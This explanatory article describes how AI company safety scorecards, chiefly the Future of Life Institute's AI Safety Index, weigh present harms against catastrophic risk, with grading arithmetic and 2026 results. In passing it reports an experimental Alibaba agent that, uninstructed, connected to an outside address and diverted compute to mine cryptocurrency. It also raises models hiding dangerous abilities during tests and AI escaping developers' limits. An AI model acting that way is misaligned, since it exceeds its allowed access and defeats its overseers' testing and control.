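# AI company safety ratings: how they combine present harms and catastrophic risk

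## What is a company-level AI safety rating, and which harms does it try to cover?

A company-level AI safety rating, or scorecard, is a published score for how an AI developer handles safety as a whole. A benchmark, by contrast, measures one model with a fixed set of questions or tasks. Since 2023, a university centre, two nonprofits and one independent researcher have published scorecards comparing the firms behind the best-known AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The best known is the AI Safety Index, which is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and gives each company a letter grade. In the Summer 2026 edition, the highest grade was Anthropic's C+, and three of the nine companies failed.

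The publishers disagree about what such a score should cover. The Index averages evidence about current harm from AI with evidence about preparation for possible catastrophes. SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose scores are percentages, rates only preparation for catastrophes.

### Why rate the company

Most measurement in AI focuses on models. A model test can show how often a chatbot refused dangerous requests on the day of the test. It can't show why the company ran that test and skipped another, or who could have blocked the model's release if the results had been bad. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring companies too, because companies make the core decisions that shape the technology and their incentives steer its development.

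Many of those decisions concern what to test, when to release, who can stop a release and what to tell outsiders. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives an example of each. No company ran a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to do harm) on the flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' consent. Only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave.

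Rating a company requires deciding what counts as part of it, and a set of ratings can leave out important developers. The Index's reviewers counted some lawsuits over Character.ai against Google DeepMind, although a separate company runs that chatbot service. In a comment on *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of its first ratings, a reader objected that focusing on leading companies treats them as the only force that matters, when developers of open-source models are also a growing source of risk. The objection seems right about coverage, because a scorecard compares only the companies on it, and the total danger from AI could rise even if all their scores improved.

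### Present harm and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, or that people allege they cause. Adam Raine's family, for instance, sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 Index criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual abuse images of children on a mass scale and to make fake nude pictures of real people, including minors.

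Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from AI. For example, a model might give someone with basic technical training enough help to make and use a biological weapon, or a company might lose control of an AI system that acts on its own and gets around the limits its developers set. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, where the harm would threaten humanity's survival or future.

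Present harms and catastrophic risks call for different evidence. For present harms, a rater can look at what has happened and how models behave now. The Index's Current Harms domain uses scores from public safety benchmarks, safeguards such as privacy protection, and documented incidents, along with the company's response to each. This evidence is stronger than a promise, but it is incomplete. Some harms, such as psychosis that people associate with chatbot use, are hard to count or to trace to one company, and the Future of Life Institute itself tells readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. Lawsuits are allegations until a court decides them, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will probably face more of them than a small one whose product is no safer.

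A rating cannot draw on a record of past AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat its purpose. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers learned from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI, gives several reasons why AI developers may not be able to rely on this approach. Some possible harms are irreversible or global, so there would be no second chance. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards. A model could hide dangerous abilities during a test, and competition pushes companies to move quickly.

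So the rater has to judge the company's preparation, including its plans, its thresholds (levels of capability or risk at which it has promised to act) and its safeguards, such as filters on what a model will answer and security against theft of the model. The rater can also use dangerous-capability evaluations, which many companies run to check, for instance, how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. These measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, but the rater still has to judge whether the company's plan would then work, because no past event can settle that.

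The two kinds of harm overlap somewhat. Companies' plans for catastrophe typically cover cyberattacks, but one Index reviewer listed cybersecurity, along with psychosis and suicide, among the largest risks that have already come true.

### From indicator to overall score

Scorecards have a common structure. An indicator is one item of evidence that the rater collects about every company, such as whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its public release. The rater groups indicators into domains, each of which receives one grade, and combines those grades into an overall score. The Summer 2026 edition of the Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Its Risk Assessment domain contains the indicator on outside access and five others. In the Index, outside experts grade each domain, and the letters stand for numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, so the grades can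 be averaged.

To combine grades, a rater gives each indicator or domain a weight, which is the share of the overall score it determines. Suppose a rater grades two companies from 0 to 4 in two domains. Company A gets 4.0 for present harms and 1.0 for catastrophic risk, while company B gets 2.0 and 2.5.

- With equal weights, A scores 0.50 × 4.0 + 0.50 × 1.0 = 2.50 and B scores 0.50 × 2.0 + 0.50 × 2.5 = 2.25, so A leads.
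- With 25% on present harms and 75% on catastrophic risk, A scores 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.75 and B scores 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 2.375, so B leads.

The order flipped between the two lines only because the rater changed an opinion about which danger matters more; neither company did anything different. Every overall score contains an opinion of this kind, even a plain average, since equal weights are also a choice. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard website AI Lab Watch (2025), says there that his weights and his scores on particular criteria are "largely judgment calls".

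### Safety frameworks

Much of the evidence about catastrophic risk comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

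Stelling and colleagues divide a good framework into four parts. In risk identification, the company works out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet. In risk analysis, it states how much risk it will accept and which measurable signs would show a model is approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

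Most frameworks center on if-then promises. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, had a threshold called High for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A further threshold, Critical, covers models that can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

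Raters read these documents because they are public and because many companies have written one, so a rater can ask the same questions about each. A framework also puts a company's promises in writing before a dangerous model exists, so outsiders can notice if the company weakens them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Half a year later, the Index's reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own.

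Frameworks now have some legal force too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office.

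Still, a framework records what a company promises, so a rater who reads only frameworks learns little about whether the company keeps those promises. Not all frameworks are limited to catastrophic risk. The one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are present harms. Four of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no framework.

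### The publishers and their aims

The Future of Life Institute says it aims to reduce large-scale risks and steer powerful technologies, above all AI, to benefit humanity. When it released the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it wanted ordinary people to be able to see how the companies were doing on safety. The Index has had domains for current harms and existential safety from the start, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) describes its subject as companies' efforts to manage "both immediate harms and catastrophic risks".

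The institute also openly campaigns on AI policy. When the new grades came out in July 2026, Tegmark said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another tracks how companies engage with proposed safety laws. Seven outside reviewers assign the grades, which limits the institute's influence over any one grade. But the institute picks the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, so its policy views can influence the choice of indicators more than the grading.

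SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, described their purpose as developing a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk as their systems grow in power and use (Chow, 2024, in *TIME*). In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI also complained that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made no explicit reference to the risk-management methods that other industries have refined for decades. It hoped that ratings would push companies to improve, and that policymakers, investors and firms that build on AI models would use them.

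Stein-Perlman writes on his site that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he collects actions that companies could take to prevent one. When he announced a rebuilt version of his scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he mostly sees it as a collection of information. A reader asked him what a score of 37% meant.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much companies disclose about the large general-purpose models they build. The center hopes it will lead them to disclose more. The 100 indicators range from water use in training to risk thresholds. A company can earn a point by describing a practice openly, whether or not the practice is safe. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 in 2025 is therefore not evidence that its models are less dangerous than those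 of Anthropic or OpenAI, which scored much lower.

| Scorecard (first edition) | Publisher | What it rates | Scale | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (December 2024) | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies (Summer 2026) | Letters, A+ to F | Present harms and catastrophic risk |
| SaferAI's ratings (October 2024) | SaferAI | Risk management, as set out in twelve companies' safety frameworks (2025) | 0 to 5 at first, later 0 to 100% | Catastrophic risk |
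| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | What seven companies do about extreme risks (July 2025) | 0 to 100% | Catastrophic risk |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (October 2023) | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | How much thirteen companies disclose (2025) | 0 to 100 | Neither directly; disclosure relevant to both |

These scorecards share some of their indicators and evidence. The Future of Life Institute's Index takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, and uses Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research for its Existential Safety domain. When the Index and SaferAI both rank the same company first, they agree partly because of this shared material.

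## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a grade?

The Future of Life Institute put together the Summer 2026 edition, the Index's fourth, in about three months. In April it chose the companies and emailed them a questionnaire. On 3 June it stopped collecting evidence and sent what it had to seven outside reviewers, who gave the companies letter grades in six domains. The institute averaged the grades and published the results in July. The averaging is simple enough to check by hand. Most of the judgment comes earlier, when the institute decides what the reviewers will read and each reviewer decides which parts of it matter most.

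### Choosing the companies and the indicators

The institute looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. It judged capability by the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It chose five American-owned companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and France's Mistral.

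These rules leave some room for choice. DeepSeek had no model near the top ten when the Future of Life Institute selected companies, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continued investment in advanced research. DeepSeek then released a new model, V4, in time for the reviewers to grade it. Mistral was absent from the Winter 2025 edition, and the institute does not say whether it chose Mistral for its capability or as the European entry. Adding a company does not lower anyone else's score, because reviewers grade against absolute standards. It can change which company ranks last, and Mistral ranked last in this edition.

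Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the Winter 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute added two to the Current Harms domain, on how a company responds to serious incidents involving its products and how it governs military use of its AI. Current Harms now has nine indicators, but like every domain it still counts for one sixth of the overall score.

Information Sharing has ten indicators, Risk Assessment has six, and Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. If a reviewer weights every indicator within a domain equally, each indicator in a four-indicator domain determines about 4.2% of the overall score, and each one in Information Sharing determines about 1.7%. A company's support for outside safety researchers, an Existential Safety indicator, would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompts. The institute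 does not claim to have intended this, and reviewers can avoid it because they are free to weight the indicators however they like.

### Collecting the evidence

Most of the evidence is public. The Future of Life Institute's staff read system cards (company documents describing a model's abilities, tests and limits), research papers, policies, blog posts, and interviews and testimony by executives. They added benchmark results, press reports and assessments by independent research groups. Where possible, they used companies' own documents rather than second-hand accounts, but they relied on investigative journalists for practices that companies had not disclosed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who want to report risks, helped analyze whistleblowing policies.

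A survey of 35 questions was meant to fill the gaps. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing, six concern outside testing before a release, three concern companies' internal use of their own models, and nine concern safety practices, frameworks and teams, which accounts for 34 of the 35. For this edition, the institute revised two questions to ask about each outside tester's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. Reviewers can therefore credit a company for outside testing but give less weight to a tester who depends on its money. They concluded that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of those companies' outside testers.

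Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition. The previous edition also had five participants, a number the institute presented as a win for transparency in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

A company that doesn't answer the survey can lower its grade in two ways. One Information Sharing indicator records whether the company answered, and the company also loses the chance to tell reviewers about things it hasn't published. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind could partly make up for that by describing theirs in the survey or by pointing to related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

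The deadline also limited the evidence the reviewers saw. On 10 June, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Iran. The Future of Life Institute discusses the interview in its introduction, but the reviewers' evidence file had closed a week earlier. The reviewers still criticised Anthropic over the reported link to the strike, so seeing the interview might not have changed much. A company that changed its policy in the second week of June would have to wait for the next edition to get credit for it.

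### What a reviewer reads

Every reviewer received all the grading sheets, which total about 85 pages. Each domain's sheet opens with a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. Each indicator has a definition, an explanation of why it matters, any related provisions in European or American law, and a table with a column for each company.

The Future of Life Institute includes the summaries of Chinese rules because American companies tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies tend to follow laws, official standards and drafts of future rules. The institute thinks it is unclear which kind of commitment companies are more likely to keep, so it lets the reviewers decide. For Risk Assessment, reviewers read that no binding national rule in China addresses the most serious risks from advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists some dangerous abilities, including help with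 biological weapons, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. The institute sets no allowance for this, so each reviewer decides how far it excuses a Chinese company that has published nothing about tests for dangerous abilities.

Under the Risk Assessment indicator on human uplift trials, a company should ideally use realistic tasks, include people with relevant expertise, remove the model's safety filters and publish the results. Reviewers also see a note that the EU code of practice lists uplift studies as examples of suitable tests.

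In Anthropic's column, the reviewer finds three facts:

- Anthropic describes uplift trials as part of its general process for assessing risk.
- It did not run one on Claude Opus 4.7, the model under review. It relied on expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), long tasks that the model carried out with tools, and tests of knowledge and skill.
- It had run two on the previous model, Opus 4.6. One tested whether AI could serve as an "expert creative biologist", and in the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus.

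The column contains no points and no suggested grade. A strict reviewer could give Anthropic no credit here, because the domain covers current flagship models and Anthropic did not run the trial on its current flagship. Another could give some credit, reasoning that Opus 4.7 is a modest update, that trials on the previous model are still informative, and that six of the nine companies have nothing in their columns. That reviewer would also have to decide how to treat Google DeepMind, whose column mentions a randomised laboratory trial that an outside group ran with several companies' models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both readings are reasonable, but the final grade doesn't show which one a reviewer chose, because a single letter for Risk Assessment combines this judgment with those on five other indicators.

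Under dangerous-capability evaluations, the Index gives reviewers more than 200 words on how Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 for biological and chemical risks, including Anthropic's conclusion that the model needed strong safeguards, its five kinds of test, and the eleven experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned". Reviewers can't tell whether DeepSeek tested V4 for these risks and published nothing, or never tested it. All three companies received an F in the domain.

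### The panel and the grading rule

The seven reviewers volunteered, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Five are professors who work on AI: David Krueger (University of Montreal), Sharon Li (University of Wisconsin-Madison), Tegan Maharaj (HEC Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) and Yi Zeng (Renmin University of China). Robert Trager, the only new reviewer, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Sneha Revanur founded and runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

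The Future of Life Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That excludes people who work for the companies, for example, but the reviewers still hold strong views. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and in a comment the institute published with the results, he called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". It would be hard to find seven experts without opinions on the subject, and people who had never thought about catastrophic risk would make a worse panel. Still, a different panel of equally qualified people might well have graded more gently.

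The grading rule has four steps:

1. The institute assigns each reviewer the domains that match their expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain.
2. For each assigned domain, the reviewer reads the evidence on all its indicators and gives each company one letter. Reviewers do not grade the indicators separately, and the institute fixes no weights among them.
3. The institute turns the letters into grade points and averages the reviewers' points. The result is the company's domain score.
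4. The institute averages the six domain scores, so that each determines one sixth of the overall score.

The grade points follow the usual American scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute lists only the first four values and the last value of its grading scale, and the others follow the same pattern. Its web page describes a simpler scale without pluses and minuses, which can't have produced the published letter grades.

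If three reviewers grade a company's safety framework B-, C+ and C, the domain score is (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.33. That score has a weight of one sixth in the overall score, whether three reviewers or seven produced it. Each reviewer therefore determines 1/18 of the overall score through that domain if there are three reviewers, and 1/42 if there are seven. The institute does not give the number of reviewers per domain in its account of its method, so a reader can't tell where a single person's opinion counted most.

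The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which probably makes it easier for reviewers to grade harshly, especially if they collaborate with people at the companies. But readers see only the average grade, not how much the reviewers disagreed. Three grades of C+ produce a domain score of 2.3, and so do a B+, a C+ and a D+. The written comments hint at disagreements but don't show how many points separated the reviewers. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for example, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported whistleblowers or retaliation there.

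### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall score | Overall letter | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
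| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, below its published score of 2.66. Every other company's grades also average below its published score. The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down only when it assigns letters, so a domain score of 2.65 would appear as a C+ (2.3). This would also explain how Mistral could get an F in five domains and still score 0.33 overall, because the panel's F covers any score below 0.7 and can include higher grades from some reviewers.

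The table leaves out the exact domain scores, and some rankings depend on them. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there, so OpenAI's lead must come from the unpublished decimals. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have identical letters except in governance, where Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. The letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, but Z.ai finished ahead by 0.01.

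Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud means very little. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them raising Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+ would add 0.3 / 5 / 6 = 0.01 to its overall score, about enough to erase that lead. A single reviewer could produce the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth only by disagreeing wildly with the rest across nearly every domain. The division between the top three companies and the others is therefore much more reliable than the exact order of the lower six.

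The institute's documents give OpenAI two different grades. The table has a C, down from a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition, while the text introducing the results has a C+. Both give a score of 2.28. The C is almost certainly right, because a C+ requires 2.3 and the institute rounds down elsewhere.

The Summer 2026 edition is the latest. The Future of Life Institute's home page lists it among recent projects and shows no successor. The institute describes the Index as biannual and released the Winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025, so the next one would be due around the end of 2026.

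### Limits of the method

The Future of Life Institute admits that companies control most of what it knows about them, so it can't always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices. DeepSeek's column for biological risk is empty, for example, and the panel's F could reflect either problem. If the F is justified because a company should have to show that its practices are safe when the stakes are this high, then it partly measures disclosure, even though Risk Assessment is supposed to cover the quality of the tests.

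The institute sometimes has to use indirect measures. Companies rarely publish details of their security, so reviewers cannot judge how well a company protects its models from theft. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create, but a company could test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still guard the model poorly. The institute also acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as whether staff take safety seriously when nobody is watching.

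The institute can't independently verify companies' claims, and it assumes that official reports are true. Reviewers learned about Anthropic's biological testing, for example, from Anthropic's own system card. Outside testers, benchmarks and journalists provide a partial check, but much of the evidence about testing for catastrophic risk still comes from the company under review. The grades will therefore be too low for careful companies that disclose little and too high for companies that exaggerate. Grades that are too high are probably more dangerous, since people are more likely to rely on a good grade than on a bad one.

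The institute also accepts that reviewers who weigh the indicators themselves can apply different standards to the same evidence. There is a reasonable case for this, because a fixed formula would have to set the value of an uplift trial in advance, regardless of whether the company tested its newest model or the previous one, or whether that model was capable enough for the trial to matter. An expert can take those differences into account. But when grades differ, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about what a company had done or about how much it mattered. The institute could easily fix part of this by publishing the exact domain scores and the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without naming the reviewers.

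## Which parts of the Index concern present harms, and which concern catastrophe?

The Future of Life Institute does not say which of its six domains concern present harms and which concern catastrophe. Current Harms is the only domain whose name makes this clear. The sorting in this table is therefore an interpretation, based on the institute's definition of each domain and the evidence it sent to the reviewers.

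| Domain | Harm it mainly concerns | Indicators | Share of overall score | Best grade | Average grade points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | Present | 9 | 1/6 | B- | 1.3 |
| Risk Assessment | Catastrophic | 6 | 1/6 | C+ | 1.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | Catastrophic | 4 | 1/6 | B- | 1.2 |
| Existential Safety | Catastrophic | 4 | 1/6 | D+ | 0.4 |
| Governance and Accountability | Both | 4 | 1/6 | B | 1.0 |
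| Information Sharing | Both | 10 | 1/6 | B+ | 1.6 |

The last column averages the grade points for the published letters of all nine companies.

Since the domains have equal weight, present harm determines one sixth of the overall score, catastrophic risk determines one half, and practices that serve both determine one third. The 37 indicators are split more evenly, with 9 (24%) on present harm, 14 (38%) on catastrophic risk and 14 on both. The institute says it has an Existential Safety domain because planning for existential risk is urgent and the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. It gives no reason for having three domains on catastrophe and one on present harm.

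Readers can easily mistake half of the score for all of it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), *Fortune*'s article on the Winter 2025 edition, used the phrase "an existential safety index" in its headline, even though the reviewers had also graded current harms.

### The shared domains

The Governance and Accountability domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. It concerns both present harms and catastrophe, because an employee could use the same hotline to report a chatbot that harms children or a plan to skip a test for biological weapons. Reviewers gave credit for whistleblowing policies that cover breaches of the company's safety framework and misleading statements to regulators. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

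Some of the evidence in this domain concerns neither kind of AI harm. Reviewers criticised Alibaba Cloud for retaliating against someone who reported a sexual assault. That is relevant to whether its employees would dare to report a dangerous model. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent.

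Information Sharing is more concerned with catastrophe than with present harms. Three of its ten indicators concern only very large-scale risks: whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whether it kept the Seoul commitments on severe risks, and whether its leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. None concerns only present harms. If a reviewer weights all ten equally, those three make up 5% of the overall score, and counting them as catastrophic risk would raise that category's share from 50% to 55%.

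The evidence on lobbying leans the same way. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, for backtracking on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. They found a gap between Google's conduct on policy and the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement. A reviewer who thought these laws were badly designed would presumably grade the same record differently.

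### What the benchmarks in Current Harms test

The institute says Current Harms covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Four of the nine indicators are collections of benchmark tests:

- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Another measures social bias.
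- **AIR-Bench 2024**, which Stanford also runs, has 5,694 tests in 314 categories of risk drawn from government rules and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refused.
- **TrustLLM** covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, using more than 30 datasets.
- **The AI Dashboard** of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, averages six tests. They measure, among other things, whether a model lies under pressure, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether attackers can manipulate it when it acts as an agent.

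| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | AI Dashboard (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Meta | none | none | none | none | D- |
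| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, had no results on four of the nine indicators, so Meta's D- must rest on the other five. The companies' TrustLLM scores barely differ, since seven of the eight are between 0.57 and 0.62.

Google DeepMind's published HELM Safety score of 0.87 also has a problem, because it averages only four of the five tests. It leaves out the social bias test, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.99. Averaging all five tests gives Gemini 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. The zero may come from a failed test run, but the grading sheet has no explanation, so reviewers who noticed it had to guess.

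One test on the AI Dashboard is really about catastrophic risk. It consists of expert-level virology questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause great harm. Lower scores are better on the dashboard. Claude scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 84.0, so Claude presumably refused far more of the questions. This test accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the dashboard. Without it, Anthropic would average 33.3 and OpenAI 33.9.

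### Safeguards, watermarks and privacy

Three indicators concern what the institute calls digital responsibility. One is whether people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their best models with no protection against tampering, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the safeguards away. The other six companies keep the weights of their flagship models private.

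The privacy indicator considers, among other things, whether users can run a powerful model on their own machines without sending data to the company. They can do that only if the company publishes the weights or offers a private installation, so this indicator favors publishing weights, while another counts it against the company. Both judgments are reasonable, but a reviewer has to decide which matters more.

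The privacy indicator also covers whether companies train models on what users type. All nine do so by default, though several exempt business customers. Anthropic used to ask consumers for permission, but in August 2025 it switched to training on their conversations unless they opt out.

Watermarking marks AI-generated text or images so that people can identify them. Google DeepMind marks both with its SynthID system. The institute credits the three Chinese companies with watermarking because a 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. OpenAI attaches identifying data to images, but users can remove it. OpenAI has also developed a text watermark but has not released it. The institute found no watermarking at xAI or Mistral.

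### Incidents and the grades

The written comments suggest that xAI received an F because of Grok's record rather than its benchmark scores. xAI matched Google DeepMind, which received a C, on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and did better on the AI Dashboard. The grading sheet cites researchers' finding that Grok created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI first blamed users and later announced technical limits, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the standalone Grok app.

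Reviewers saw this evidence under the new indicator on serious incidents. For OpenAI, the sheet includes a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. The company only banned the account, and the attacker opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised and promised stronger procedures for notifying police. Meta's entry includes a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against the company for misleading consumers about its platforms' safety and endangering children. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms as a whole, and Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial.

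The record also includes incidents that are hard to compare with these because they didn't come from anything an AI model did. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone who found it. Mistral's entry is the theft of its own source code and training data.

Two other incidents are small versions of the catastrophes that the other domains cover. An experimental Alibaba agent, without instructions, opened a connection from the company's network to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and reviewers credited the company with handling the incident properly. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. Anthropic's tests for cyberattack abilities count under Risk Assessment.

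Anthropic's B- reflects strong benchmark results and what one reviewer called good "hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance. Mistral's F fits its results, which were the worst on all four benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud's C- is harder to explain, because the company had the best HELM Safety score and reviewers thought it had performed better than expected. Its privacy policy may have counted against it, because users cannot keep their anonymised content out of training.

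The institute admits that the domain probably understates the extent of harm. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The domain has no indicators for several harms that the institute lists as hard to measure, including concentration of power and damage to education, independent thinking and the environment. The institute says it intends to cover more of these in later editions.

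### The dispute over military use

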